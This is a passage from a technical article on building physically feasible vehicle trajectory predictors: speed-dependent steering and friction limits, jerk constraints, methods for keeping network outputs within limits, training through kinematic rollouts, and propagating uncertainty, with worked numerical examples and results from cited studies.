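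The set of allowed commands may also be empty if the steering or the acceleration may change only gradually. This cannot happen when the limits cover only acceleration, curvature, lateral acceleration and reversing, because the vehicle may then always drive straight on at constant speed. *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints* (Kiemel and Kröger, 2020) shows the problem on a robot arm. A joint moving towards its end stop can stay within every limit during the next interval and still be going too fast to stop in time. Kiemel and Kröger's software therefore permits only accelerations that leave at least one valid choice at every later step.

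Rodríguez-Vidal and colleagues also use induction over the rollout, but they use it to prove that each sequence of commands gives exactly one trajectory, which varies smoothly with the commands. That property helps training, but the proof doesn't cover tyre forces, and their bicycle model permits a steering angle of 0.6 radians at any speed. At 20 m/s, with their wheelbase of 2.9 m, that angle would mean a lateral acceleration of 94 m/s².

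### Why fixed limits fall short

No single fixed range for a turning command works at all speeds, although a fixed range is the simplest limit to set. The highest yaw rate the example car can reach within its limits is 0.89 rad/s. A fixed limit at this value would allow commands that turn a stationary car on the spot at 51° per second, or make a car at 20 m/s corner at 17.9 m/s². A fixed limit of 0.2 rad/s would be safe at 20 m/s, but at 5 m/s it would rule out any turn tighter than 25 m in radius, so the car could not get round an ordinary street corner.

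A curvature limit prevents this pivoting but barely restricts turning at high speed. At 20 m/s, the example car's limit of 0.2 per metre allows a lateral acceleration of 0.2 × 20² = 80 m/s², about eight times gravity. Cui and colleagues put fixed limits of 8 m/s² of acceleration and 45° of steering on their forecasts, which also allow impossible lateral accelerations at high speed. A lateral acceleration limit alone permits impossibly tight turns at low speed.

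### A limit that depends on speed

The steering geometry and the lateral acceleration each restrict the yaw rate, and the car has to respect both. Converted to yaw rates, the two limits are speed × maximum curvature and maximum lateral acceleration / speed, and the lower one applies:

|yaw rate| ≤ min(speed × maximum curvature, maximum lateral acceleration / speed)

The two terms are equal when the speed squared is the maximum lateral acceleration divided by the maximum curvature. For the example car, that is 4 / 0.2 = 20, so the crossover speed is about 4.5 m/s. The steering geometry sets the limit below that speed, and the lateral acceleration sets it above.

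| Speed | Limit from curvature | Limit from lateral acceleration | Yaw rate allowed | Tightest radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 0 | none | 0 | – |
| 2 m/s | 0.40 rad/s | 2.00 rad/s | 0.40 rad/s | 5 m |
| 4.5 m/s | 0.89 rad/s | 0.89 rad/s | 0.89 rad/s | 5 m |
| 10 m/s | 2.00 rad/s | 0.40 rad/s | 0.40 rad/s | 25 m |
| 20 m/s | 4.00 rad/s | 0.20 rad/s | 0.20 rad/s | 100 m |

For a network that outputs curvature, the same limit is |curvature| ≤ min(maximum curvature, maximum lateral acceleration / speed²). The example car's maximum steering angle in either direction falls from 30° at low speed to 1.7° at 20 m/s.

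Polack and colleagues write the limit as a maximum steering angle for each speed, using their 0.5 μg threshold for the kinematic bicycle model. The arcsine in their formula is undefined below about 2.7 m/s (for the example car's dimensions on a dry road), so the software must switch to the mechanical steering limit at those speeds. *Planning and Tracking Control of Full Drive-by-Wire Electric Vehicles in Unstructured Scenario* (2023) caps the steering angle at 25° and the yaw rate at 0.85 μg divided by speed. A limit of 0.85 μg is reasonable for keeping a car from sliding, but a kinematic rollout loses accuracy well below that limit.

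A heavily loaded lorry may roll over in a turn before its tyres lose grip. *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Navigation with a Clothoid-Based Lateral Controller* (2026) describes simulated tests that applied sudden steering inputs of different sizes at different speeds and recorded the curvature at which the vehicle rolled over. This limit falls as speed rises. An engineer should set the command limits below these values by a margin, since the vehicle rolls over at them.

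The speed also changes within a step. If the example car starts a half-second step at 10 m/s with a curvature of 0.04 per metre, it is at its lateral acceleration limit of 4 m/s². If it then accelerates at 2 m/s², it ends the step at 11 m/s with a lateral acceleration of 4.8 m/s², which is over the limit. The software should therefore choose the acceleration first and then compute the curvature limit from the higher of the starting and final speeds, here 4 / 11² = 0.033 per metre. Yaw-rate commands also need a check at the lower speed, because the curvature rises as the car slows down. If the car stops within the step, only a yaw rate of zero passes this check.

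### Braking and cornering on the same tyres

Separate limits on braking and cornering are still too generous, because both use the same grip. The usual approximation is the friction circle:

√(longitudinal acceleration² + lateral acceleration²) ≤ μg

*VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) limits the vector sum of a simulated car's braking and cornering accelerations to μg, with μ set to 0.8 on dry road, 0.4 on wet road and 0.2 on snow. The limits are therefore 7.8, 3.9 and 2.0 m/s². Braking at 8 m/s² while cornering at 4 m/s² requires 8.9 m/s², which exceeds the limit even on dry road. On wet road, a car rounding a bend of 25 m radius at 8 m/s uses 2.6 m/s² for cornering, which leaves 3.0 m/s² for braking instead of the full 3.9.

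When a command exceeds the budget, the software has to decide what to give up. Less braking keeps the car on its path but lengthens the stop, while less steering does the opposite. A procedure that gives braking priority looks like this:

1. Cap the acceleration at what the engine, the brakes and μg allow.
2. Compute the speed at the end of the step, and stop the car at zero if the result is negative.
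3. Take the higher of the starting and final speeds.
4. Compute the lateral acceleration that remains, √((μg)² − acceleration²), and reduce it to the car's own lateral limit if that is lower.
5. Divide by the speed squared to get the curvature limit, and cap it at the car's maximum curvature.

For the example car at 8 m/s on the wet road, braking at 3 m/s² leaves 2.5 m/s² for cornering. This limits curvature to 2.5 / 8² ≈ 0.04 per metre, a minimum radius of about 25 m. The car's normal lateral limit of 4 m/s² would have allowed a radius of 16 m.

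An engine usually cannot accelerate a car as hard as the tyres allow, so *A Convex Optimization Approach to Smooth Trajectories for Motion Planning* (2015) combines the circle with a cap on drive force and a minimum turning radius. *A Simple Dynamic Model for Aggressive, Near-Limits Trajectory Planning* derives the achievable accelerations from a more detailed vehicle model and finds that they form a more complex shape than the circle, one that changes slightly with speed. An error in μ matters far more than either refinement because μ scales the whole circle.

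Yang and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong μ. In their hardest scenario, a car on snow had to stay in its lane and stop behind another car that braked hard. A controller with μ fixed at 0.8 succeeded in 9 of 18 runs, and typically failed by leaving the lane. A controller that adjusted its limits to the road surface succeeded in all 18. It identified the surface by running a vision-language model on a camera image every two seconds. The snow was a texture laid over a simulated road, and the system used the simulator's friction value for that surface. The result therefore shows the benefit of a correct μ, but not whether μ can be estimated from camera images on a real road, where two snowy surfaces may differ widely in grip.

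*Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) suggests always underestimating friction so that the guarantee holds. This is sound for the ego vehicle, which then drives more slowly than it needs to, but risky for forecasting other vehicles. Another driver may use all the available grip, and a model that assumes too low a friction coefficient μ cannot predict the resulting swerve. Limits for other vehicles should therefore rule out only what is physically impossible.

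### Steering rate, jerk and stopping

A steering-rate limit removes the jumps in steering that the unicycle and bicycle models otherwise allow. Polack and colleagues limit the steering rate to 0.5 radians (29°) per second. At that rate, the example car needs about one second to go from straight ahead to full lock. The software can enforce the limit by storing the last steering angle and allowing a change of at most 14° per half-second step.

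Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, matters mostly for comfort. *Critical Zones for Comfortable Collision Avoidance with a Leading Vehicle* (2023) converts comfort limits into steering limits, using the fact that a constant steering rate produces a steady lateral jerk. At constant speed and small angles, the highest allowed steering rate is the jerk limit times the wheelbase, divided by the speed squared. With an illustrative jerk limit of 4 m/s³, the example car may steer at 27° per second at 5 m/s but only 1.7° per second at 20 m/s. In that paper's example, friction is stricter than the comfort limit on lateral acceleration only when μ is 0.285 or less, so on most roads a car that stays within the comfort limit also stays well within its grip.

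Jerk limits can delay emergency braking. At 4 m/s³, a car takes two seconds to reach a deceleration of 8 m/s². A planner needs a second, looser set of limits for emergencies, and forecasts of other cars should not include comfort limits at all.

Limits on rates of change also create states from which a violation is unavoidable. Suppose a car must not exceed 10 m/s, is accelerating at 2 m/s², and has a jerk limit of 2 m/s³. It needs one second to bring its acceleration to zero and gains another 1 m/s in that time. At 9.5 m/s it is still under the speed limit but can no longer avoid breaking it. A valid state must therefore satisfy speed + acceleration² / (2 × jerk limit) ≤ 10 m/s whenever the car is accelerating. This formula assumes that the software can change the jerk at any moment. Kiemel and Kröger found that a motion library built on that assumption worked at 300 decisions per second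 but broke position and speed limits at 10 per second, so the condition must account for the time between decisions.

The rule against rolling backwards can conflict with a jerk limit too. If a car is moving at 1 m/s and braking at 4 m/s², releasing the brakes at 4 m/s³ takes one second, by which time the computed speed is −1 m/s. The software should instead hold the speed at zero and ignore the jerk at standstill, since real cars also jolt slightly when they stop.

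Rodríguez-Vidal and colleagues clamp the speed at zero in their clothoid model but not in their bicycle model, where acceleration equals a fixed gain times throttle minus brake. With their gain of 1.0 and eight half-second steps, full braking from standstill moves the car almost 9 m backwards. If the gain is in m/s², as the equation implies, the car also cannot brake harder than 1 m/s², so it needs at least ten seconds to stop from 10 m/s. Excluding ordinary driving is as serious a fault as allowing impossible driving, and an engineer can detect it by counting how many recorded manoeuvres fall outside the limits.

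### Clipping, squashing, projection and re-scaling

Given the allowed set, the software can keep the network's output inside it in several ways. All give the same guarantee, but they affect learning differently. A network learns from gradients, which measure how much the result would change if an output changed slightly. A zero gradient gives no information about which way to adjust that output.

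At 20 m/s, the example car's curvature limit is 0.01 per metre. The table shows the curvature each method produces at this speed for a moderate and an excessive request, with the gradient of that curvature in brackets.

| Method | Request of 0.004 per metre | Request of 0.03 per metre |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping to ±0.01 | 0.0040 (1) | 0.0100 (0) |
| Squashing with tanh, scaled to ±0.01 | 0.0038 (0.86) | 0.00995 (0.01) |
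| Linear re-scaling from ±0.2 to ±0.01 | 0.0002 (0.05) | 0.0015 (0.05) |

Clipping replaces any value outside the permitted range with the nearest limit. It leaves permitted commands unchanged and takes little computation. *TrueÆdapt* (2020) clips the accelerations of a robot arm to a range that the software recalculates at each step, which took at most 0.9 ms for seven joints. The drawback is that the gradient is zero outside the range. If a network outputs three times the permitted curvature, the position error provides no gradient to reduce it. The acceleration commands can still receive a gradient, because the curvature limit depends on speed. If the software passes gradients through the calculation of the limit, training can lower the speed to allow a tighter turn.

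Squashing passes the raw output through an S-shaped function such as tanh, which stays between −1 and 1, and multiplies the result by the limit. The gradient never reaches zero but becomes very small when the raw output is large. Rodríguez-Vidal and colleagues use tanh for steering and the sigmoid function, which runs from 0 to 1, for throttle and brake. They also clamp speed and curvature, but acknowledge that these clamps are not smooth where they take effect, so their proof of smoothness applies only while the clamps are inactive.

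The multiplier matters more than the choice of function. If it is always the low-speed limit of 0.2 per metre, only 5% of the output range is usable for steering at 20 m/s, and a separate cap must still enforce the lateral limit. If the multiplier is instead the limit at the current speed, the network can use the whole range at every speed.

Projection chooses the allowed command closest to the requested one. For a single command, this is the same as clipping. For the friction circle, it reduces braking and cornering by the same factor, so a request for 8 m/s² of braking and 4 m/s² of cornering on the dry road becomes 7.0 and 3.5 m/s². *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf and colleagues, 2025) shows that projection removes the gradient in the direction of the correction. In the friction example, the network could still learn to adjust the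 balance between braking and cornering, but not that its combined request is too large.

Linear re-scaling maps the network's whole output range onto the allowed range. Kiemel and Kröger use an output m between −1 and 1:

acceleration = minimum + (1 + m) / 2 × (maximum − minimum)

Every output is then allowed, and different outputs give different commands. However, the command that an output produces depends on the state. If a car can brake at 8 m/s² and accelerate at 3 m/s², an output of zero means braking at 2.5 m/s², which is an odd default. Mapping the two halves of the range separately keeps an output of zero at zero acceleration.

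*Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) extends re-scaling to commands that restrict each other, as braking and cornering do. One of its methods draws a line from the centre of the allowed set through the requested command and moves all points on the line towards the centre by the same proportion. The paper tests this method in reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from rewards. In four simulated control tasks, networks trained with this method or either of two related ones learned faster and reached higher rewards than those trained without restrictions.

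Walter and colleagues compared this radial re-scaling with projection in training that passes gradients through a simulator, which is close to training a predictor through a rollout. On a task of balancing a quadrotor, the average score was −157 without limits, −251 with re-scaling and −333 with projection (higher is better). With a small added penalty for the distance between requested and corrected commands, projection matched unrestricted training. When they treated the gradient of the re-scaling as 1, a common shortcut, five of 30 runs across three tasks failed to converge. Their general-purpose solver made training five to ten times slower on the simplest task, but the limits in this section are short formulas that add very little computation.

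Penalising violations during training is no substitute for limiting the commands. Kiemel and Kröger trained a simulated robot arm to move as fast as possible, making 240 decisions per second. With re-scaling, none of 1,000 trajectories broke a limit, and the joints averaged 91% of their top speed. With a reward that shrank gradually near the limits, 8% of trajectories broke one, and the joints averaged 51% of top speed. With a reward that dropped to zero at a violation, 53% of trajectories broke a limit, and the average was 71%. The arm is an easier case than a car, because its joint limits are known exactly, whereas road conditions are uncertain.

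For a predictor trained through a rollout, tanh scaled to the current limit is a good default. It leaves gentle commands almost unchanged, has a nonzero gradient everywhere and can't exceed the limit.

### A per-step allowed set for comfortable driving

Rothenhäusler and colleagues tested state-dependent limits on a large scale in September 2026. They used reinforcement learning to train networks to drive all the vehicles in recorded traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Such networks normally choose from a fixed grid, here seven accelerations by 13 steering rates, and the simulator does not limit the resulting acceleration or jerk. Networks trained this way learn to avoid collisions by braking and swerving at the last moment in ways no passenger would accept.

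The study's limits cover acceleration, braking, lateral acceleration, and jerk in both directions. An "aggressive" profile uses the extremes observed in human driving, and a "normal" profile uses thresholds for seated passengers. Both profiles are well within what tyres can do, so "feasible" here means comfortable under a kinematic bicycle model.

At each step of 0.1 s, the software calculates which accelerations the car may have next from the previous accelerations and the jerk limits. If the lateral acceleration is now 1.0 m/s² and the jerk limit is 4 m/s³ (an illustrative figure), the next value must lie between 0.6 and 1.4 m/s². The software then converts these ranges into limits on the commands. Lateral acceleration depends on both the steering and the new speed, so the permitted range of each command depends on the other. To handle this, the software tries 17 steering rates, calculates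 the exact range of permitted accelerations for each, and looks for a large rectangle that fits inside the permitted region. Every pair of commands in the rectangle is permitted, so the network can choose the two independently, but some permitted pairs outside the rectangle are excluded.

One version, "clipped", keeps the fixed grid and moves each choice to the nearest point in the rectangle. At high speed, this causes "grid collapse". Suppose the 13 steering rates are spread evenly over ±29° per second. At 20 m/s, the jerk limit above lets the example car change its steering by only 1.7° per second. One of the 13 choices lies inside that range and the other 12 move to its two borders, which leaves the network three distinct steering commands. The "adaptive" version spreads the grid over the rectangle again at every step. The middle choice repeats the previous command where possible and the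 outermost choices lie on the borders, so all 13 remain distinct.

The study also included networks that command jerk, with and without a grid restricted to comfortable values. Each network was trained for two billion steps on 80,000 scenes and evaluated on 10,000 others. The results are averages over three training runs.

| Limits | Commands | Reached goal | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
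| None | fixed grid, steering rate | 98.74% | 0.48% | 0.25% |
| None | fixed grid, steering angle | 98.79% | 0.49% | 0.27% |
| None | jerk | 97.68% | 1.16% | 0.53% |
| Aggressive | restricted jerk grid | 96.39% | 1.79% | 1.00% |
| Aggressive | clipped | 96.77% | 1.68% | 0.80% |
| Aggressive | adaptive | 96.89% | 1.65% | 0.71% |
| Normal | restricted jerk grid | 92.32% | 2.39% | 1.27% |
| Normal | clipped | 92.51% | 2.12% | 1.22% |
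| Normal | adaptive | 92.73% | 2.27% | 1.15% |

Without limits, the fixed-grid networks exceeded the aggressive profile in well over a quarter of their driving steps, with jerk up to 4,513% above the limit and acceleration up to 93% above. With limits, the largest overshoots were 0.26% for jerk and 0.0009% for acceleration. In about 74% of the adaptive network's steps, forward acceleration or braking was above the normal profile but within the aggressive one, so the limits did not simply produce overly cautious driving.

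Enforcing the limits reduces the share of vehicles reaching their goal by less than two percentage points, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues consider a small loss, but it more than triples the collision rate, from 0.48% to 1.65%. Without limits, vehicles avoided some collisions through manoeuvres that no real car could perform, so the 0.48% figure is too low. But a real car can also brake harder than the aggressive profile allows. The study did not include a network limited only by tyre grip, which would show how many of the extra collisions are due to limits set for comfort.

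Adaptive grids performed only slightly better than clipping. Under the aggressive profile, they raised the rate of goals reached by 0.12 percentage points and lowered the collision rate by 0.03 points, which is about the variation between training runs. Under the normal profile, the clipped network had fewer collisions. Grid collapse does occur, but it did little harm in these scenes, possibly because most of them need no fine steering at high speed. Networks that output continuous commands have no grid to collapse, but clipping still removes their gradients.

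### When the starting state leaves no allowed command

The small overshoots in that study occurred where the car's maximum steering angle prevented it from satisfying the comfort limits. The same problem can arise at the start of a rollout. Suppose a tracker reports a car at 15 m/s with a curvature of 0.04 per metre, and therefore a lateral acceleration of 9 m/s². With a jerk limit of 4 m/s³ and steps of 0.1 s, the lateral acceleration at the next step must be at least 8.6 m/s², but its limit is 4 m/s². No command satisfies both limits, and the car needs 1.25 seconds to get back within them.

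The tracker may have overestimated the speed, or the driver may really be cornering that hard. The limits can also change while the car is moving. If the ego vehicle drives round a bend of 25 m radius at 10 m/s and the road changes from dry to snowy, the available lateral acceleration drops to 2.0 m/s² and the tightest radius the car can follow becomes 51 m, so no steering command can keep it in the bend. It should have slowed to 7 m/s beforehand, which is why Yang and colleagues' controller penalises high speed before a curve.

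The software needs a rule for these cases, because otherwise it may crash or return an arbitrary command. There are several options:

- **Relax the limits in a fixed order.** The software drops comfort limits first and keeps physical ones, then picks the command that brings the vehicle back within its limits fastest. This suits most predictors.
- **Allow violations at a cost.** Polack and colleagues add a slack variable, a number that measures how far the steering exceeds its limit, and penalise it heavily. Their planner can then always return a trajectory as far as this limit is concerned, but the limit holds only when the slack is zero.
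- **Correct the starting state.** The software replaces the measured speed or curvature with the nearest valid value. This makes sense if the measurement is probably wrong. If it is right, the whole forecast starts from a motion that the car does not have.
- **Keep the last good plan.** *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* requires the car to continue with the last trajectory that passed all checks until a new one passes. This works only for the ego vehicle, and only if the old plan ends safely, for example at a standstill.

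In each case, the software should record that the starting state was invalid and the step at which the vehicle returned to a valid one. The induction can begin at that step, so the guarantee covers the trajectory from there on but not before.

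## Training a network to output commands

Driving recordings contain positions and headings, and sometimes speeds, but a command network has to output accelerations and curvatures. An engineer can train the network on these recordings in two ways. In training through the rollout, the motion model computes positions from the network's commands, and the differences from the recorded positions are converted back through the model into corrections to the commands. In training on recovered commands, the engineer first calculates which commands would have produced the recorded positions, then trains the network to copy them.

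### Gradients through the rollout

A motion model consists of additions, multiplications and a few sines and cosines, so training software can differentiate it like any other layer of a network. Cui and colleagues trained their bicycle-model layer with the same position loss as their waypoint network, without labels for acceleration or steering.

Take a rollout of three steps, in which command u₁ leads to state s₁, u₂ to s₂ and u₃ to s₃. Let g₁ be the direct effect of state s₁ on the loss, F₂ the effect of s₁ on s₂, and G₁ the effect of u₁ on s₁, with the other subscripts read the same way. The chain rule gives:

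gradient for u₁ = (g₁ + g₂F₂ + g₃F₃F₂) G₁

gradient for u₂ = (g₂ + g₃F₃) G₂

gradient for u₃ = g₃G₃

The first command affects all three positions, while the last affects only one. An early acceleration also moves the car farther than a late one, because the car has the added speed for longer. The table shows how much farther a car travels on a straight road if any one of four half-second commands is 1 m/s² higher.

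| Command | Position at 0.5 s | At 1.0 s | At 1.5 s | At 2.0 s | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.125 m | 0.375 m | 0.625 m | 0.875 m | 2.0 m |
| Second | 0 | 0.125 m | 0.375 m | 0.625 m | 1.125 m |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 0.125 m | 0.375 m | 0.5 m |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 m | 0.125 m |

If the loss adds up the absolute position errors and every predicted position is too far ahead, these sums are the gradients. The first command's gradient is N² times the last one's, where N is the number of steps. The ratio is 16 for four steps and 3,600 for 60 steps (six seconds at 10 Hz).

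Rodríguez-Vidal and colleagues allow for weights that emphasise near-term positions, but set them all to 1 in their experiments. Emphasising near-term positions would increase the imbalance. With weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, the ratio in the table rises from 16 to 24, because the last command affects only the position with the smallest weight. With simple Euler integration of the rear-axle models, the last command changes the speed and heading only after the last position has been computed, so its gradient is zero and the network never learns it.

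However, the gradients do not explode the way they can in other long chains of computation. *Trajectron++* (Salzmann, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2020) gives F and G for the unicycle model. With the state ordered as x, y, heading, speed, F has ones on its diagonal and zeros below it, so products of many such matrices grow as a power of the number of steps rather than exponentially.

Steering gradients also grow with speed. An error of 0.01 per metre in the first of the four curvature commands moves the final position sideways by 0.9 m at 10 m/s and by 3.5 m at 20 m/s. Without correction, fast driving dominates what the network learns about steering. Scaling the output to the speed-dependent curvature limit cancels this growth above the example car's crossover speed of 4.5 m/s, because the limit there falls with the square of the speed.

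### Recovering commands from recorded positions

The obvious way to get an acceleration from positions is to difference them twice:

acceleration ≈ (next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / Δt²

where Δt is the time step. If each position has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 cm, the error in the numerator is √(1 + 4 + 1) × 5 = 12 cm. At 10 Hz, Δt² is 0.01 s², so the acceleration error is about 12 m/s², more than a car can brake on a dry road. Across the direction of travel, the same error at 10 m/s means a curvature error of 0.12 per metre, or a turn of 8 m radius on a straight road. Trackers smooth their positions, so the errors in real recordings are usually less independent and the result less extreme, but a network trained on such labels would still learn mostly noise.

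The remedy is to look for a smooth sequence of commands whose rollout passes close to the recorded positions. Tikhonov regularisation adds a penalty for roughness to an ordinary least-squares fit. *Alpamayo-R1* obtains its labels this way. For acceleration, one objective of this type is:

minimise Σ (rolled-out position − recorded position)² + λ Σ (acceleration − previous acceleration)²

The sums run over all time steps, and λ sets the trade-off between position error and smoothness of the commands. On a straight road, the fit requires solving a single system of linear equations. In turns, the objective needs a similar penalty for curvature with its own weight, and the software solves it by repeated linear approximation.

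The fit filters the motion. A component that repeats every T seconds keeps a fraction 1 / (1 + (T₀/T)⁶) of its size, where T₀ depends on λ and the time step. Because of the sixth power, this fraction rises sharply from near 0 to near 1 as T passes T₀. The figures below are for the middle of a long 10 Hz recording.

| λ | T₀ | Noise left in acceleration | What remains of a motion with a 2 s period |
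|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (double differencing) | – | 12 m/s² | all |
| 0.0016 s⁴ | 1 s | 0.4 m/s² | 98% |
| 0.1 s⁴ | 2 s | 0.07 m/s² | 50% |

Either setting preserves a lane change that takes five seconds. The stronger setting halves the size of a swerve and return made within two seconds, and nearly removes a one-second steering correction. Sudden braking also becomes a gradual onset lasting about a second. This onset begins a few tenths of a second before the driver braked, because the fit uses positions before and after each moment, so the network learns to brake slightly before there is a reason to. Emergency manoeuvres are distorted most and are already rare in the data, so an engineer should choose λ by checking its effect on them rather than on average driving.

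The noise is greater at the ends of the recording, where the fit has positions on only one side. Since the first command of the horizon matters most, the fit should include a second or two of driving before the prediction starts. The loss should ignore the curvature label when the car is stationary, because its positions are then compatible with any curvature and the penalty alone determines the label.

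### Command loss and position loss

A loss on commands and a loss on positions can rank the same predictions in opposite order. In this example, a car should hold a constant speed for six seconds, and the network makes different errors in its 60 acceleration commands.

| Error in the commands | Typical command error | Position error after 6 s |
|---|---|---|
| The same error of 0.1 m/s² at every step | 0.1 m/s² | 1.80 m |
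| Independent random errors | 0.1 m/s² | 0.27 m |
| 1 m/s² once, then alternating between −2 and +2 m/s² | 2 m/s² | 0.005 m |

A command loss is the same for the first two cases, although one ends almost seven times further from the recording. It doesn't depend on whether errors accumulate or cancel, which may be one reason why Rodríguez-Vidal and colleagues found that losses on rolled-out positions track driving success better. A position loss is only weakly sensitive to late commands and hardly sensitive at all to rapid variations such as the alternating commands, which would shake the passengers with a jerk of 40 m/s³.

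Salzmann and colleagues tested the choice of loss separately from the choice of motion model. They forecast pedestrians with a model that only adds up velocities, so it imposes no turning constraint. They trained one version to match recorded velocities and another to match the accumulated positions. The position loss improved the uncertainty estimates more than the accuracy. Average displacement error was nearly the same, at 0.38 m with the velocity loss and 0.37 m with the position loss. But the negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the predicted distribution gave more probability to what actually happened, fell from −0.74 to −1.14 on average over five data sets. Salzmann and colleagues attribute the lower likelihood score to training directly on the distribution they wanted to predict.

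A sensible default is a position loss with a small command loss added. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (Chugh and Dorn, 2026) gives its command loss a weight of 0.1, but the effect of that weight depends on the units. A curvature error of 0.001 per metre, held for six seconds at 20 m/s, moves the car 7 m sideways, even though it is numerically a hundredth of an acceleration error of 0.1 m/s². Multiplying curvature errors by speed squared turns them into lateral acceleration errors, which can be compared directly with the longitudinal ones. If command labels are not available, a penalty on changes between successive commands also suppresses the shaking.

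### Several possible futures

At a junction, a car may turn left or right. A network that outputs a single command sequence and minimises squared error learns to predict their average, which is driving straight on. The rollout guarantees that the car could drive that path, but no driver would choose it. There are three main ways to avoid this.

*Mixtures* output a fixed number of command sequences with a probability for each. Cui and colleagues roll out all of them, find the one closest to the recording, and use the loss:

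loss = position error of the closest trajectory − α × log(its probability)

where α balances the two terms. Only the closest trajectory receives position gradients, so one can specialise in left turns and another in right turns. All the probabilities receive gradients. A network can also output a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) around each command, so that the sequences represent different manoeuvres and the Gaussians represent variation within a manoeuvre.

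*Discrete tokens* represent bins that divide the range of each command. The network predicts a probability for each bin, as a language model does for the next word, so the distribution can have two peaks, one for left and one for right. If the network generates the tokens in order, each command can depend on the earlier ones. *Alpamayo-R1* represents 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature as 128 tokens, and *NaviDriveVLM* also generates its output token by token.

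Rounding acceleration to bins causes errors that accumulate. With 256 bins between −8 and +8 m/s², the rounding error is at most 0.03 m/s², but if it is the same at every step, it displaces the car by up to 0.64 m after 6.4 seconds. The software that prepares the labels can prevent this by choosing each token to correct the position error left by the earlier ones. Picking a token is not differentiable, so the gradient of an ordinary position loss cannot pass back through it.

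*Diffusion and flow matching* generate a whole command sequence from random noise. In flow matching, the training software mixes a recorded sequence with noise in proportions t and 1 − t, and the network learns to predict the recorded sequence minus the noise. For example, if a scaled command is 0.5, the noise is −1 and t is 0.4, the mixture is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.4 and the correct output is 0.5 − (−1) = 1.5. Adding 1 − t times this output to the mixture gives the recorded command, −0.4 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.5. To make a prediction, the software starts from pure noise and takes a series of small steps in the direction the network predicts, ten by default in *Alpamayo-R1*, and different starting noise leads to different manoeuvres.

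The intermediate sequences in this process are partly noise, so the command limits need to apply to the finished sequence. The network also gives no direct measure of uncertainty. *Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion* (2026) describes the standard practice as sampling many possible futures and measuring their spread, which takes extra computing time in the car.

### From uncertain commands to uncertain positions

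A rollout turns a spread in the commands into a spread in the positions. The size of the position spread depends strongly on whether the command errors persist over time. The table gives the standard deviation of the position on a straight road when the starting speed is known and the acceleration has a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s².

| Time | New random error every 0.1 s | New random error every 0.5 s | One error held throughout |
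|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.09 m | 0.20 m | 0.25 m |
| 2 s | 0.26 m | 0.57 m | 1.00 m |
| 4 s | 0.73 m | 1.63 m | 4.00 m |
| 6 s | 1.34 m | 3.00 m | 9.00 m |

Independent errors in the commands partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the predicted position grows roughly with time to the power 1.5, whereas a persistent error makes it grow with time squared. Real drivers' errors are closer to persistent, since a driver who brakes harder than expected usually does so for a second or more. A network that draws independent errors at every step must therefore either exaggerate them or underestimate the spread at long horizons. Mixtures help because the choice of manoeuvre persists through the whole trajectory. The results also depend on the noise model. *Analyzing Uncertainty in the Spatial Representation of the Kinematic Bicycle Model* (2026) makes the random variation proportional to the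 size of the command, which implies almost no steering error on a straight road.

In a turn, the errors in x and y also become correlated. Suppose a car is predicted to drive for two seconds at 10 m/s with a curvature of 0.04 per metre, which would leave it heading 46° to the left. If its acceleration is 0.5 m/s² higher than predicted throughout, it ends up 1 m further along the curve, which is 0.70 m in x and 0.72 m in y. If instead its curvature is 0.004 per metre higher than predicted, it is displaced by −0.40 m in x and +0.68 m in y. If the acceleration and curvature errors are independent and have these values as their standard deviations, the position has a standard deviation of 0.80 m in x and 0.99 m in y, with a correlation of 0.29.

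Software can calculate this spread without drawing samples. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the state, which holds the variances and the correlations, and Σᵤ is that of the command, each step gives:

new Σ = F Σ Fᵀ + G Σᵤ Gᵀ

F and G are the same matrices as in the gradient calculation, and ᵀ means transpose. This is the prediction step of an extended Kalman filter, which assumes a new independent error at every step. It also treats the motion as linear, which works while the heading is fairly certain. If the heading has a standard deviation of 0.3 radians (17°), the possible positions form a curved band, and their average lies about 4% short of the straight-line distance. Sampling command sequences and simulating the motion from each one reproduces this band.

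Each sampled sequence of commands also gives a continuous path when rolled out. By contrast, if a waypoint network gives separate distributions with a standard deviation of 0.8 m for two moments 0.1 s apart, independent draws typically differ by 1.1 m, which adds an apparent 11 m/s to the vehicle's real speed.

A network that outputs commands can still produce infeasible trajectories in two ways. First, a Gaussian distribution over commands is unbounded, so some samples will exceed any limit unless the software bounds each one. Salzmann and colleagues say that their samples are guaranteed to be dynamically feasible, but with unbounded yaw rates the guarantee rules out only sideways motion. Second, the average of several rollouts is not itself a rollout. Chugh and Dorn score the average position of their samples and note that it generally differs from the rollout of the average commands. A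 planner that needs a drivable trajectory should use a rollout instead of the average.

### Trajectron++ and its successors

Salzmann and colleagues' 2020 forecaster already contained most of these elements. It chose among 25 learned behaviours and, for each, output a Gaussian over acceleration and yaw rate at every step. It then propagated the full covariance through the unicycle model with the formula above. On nuScenes, a set of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, switching from velocities to the unicycle model improved the likelihood and the final displacement error at every horizon up to four seconds. With the unicycle model, predicted cars also left the road slightly more often, until the network received a map as input.

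In *Deep Stochastic Kinematic Models for Probabilistic Motion Forecasting in Traffic*, Zheng, Son and colleagues (2024) examined how much propagating variance contributes by itself. They took Motion Transformer, a waypoint forecaster that outputs a mixture of Gaussians, reduced it from 65 million to 2 million parameters, and replaced its output with four kinds of rollout. For comparison, they rebuilt Cui and colleagues' model on the same network, once with a fixed variance and once with one that the network learned separately for each position.

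The networks forecast eight seconds of motion from one second of history in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Mean average precision (mAP) is higher when confident predictions are close to the recorded motion, and it gives rare manoeuvres such as U-turns the same weight as straight driving. The final error is measured for the closest predicted trajectory. All figures are for vehicles.

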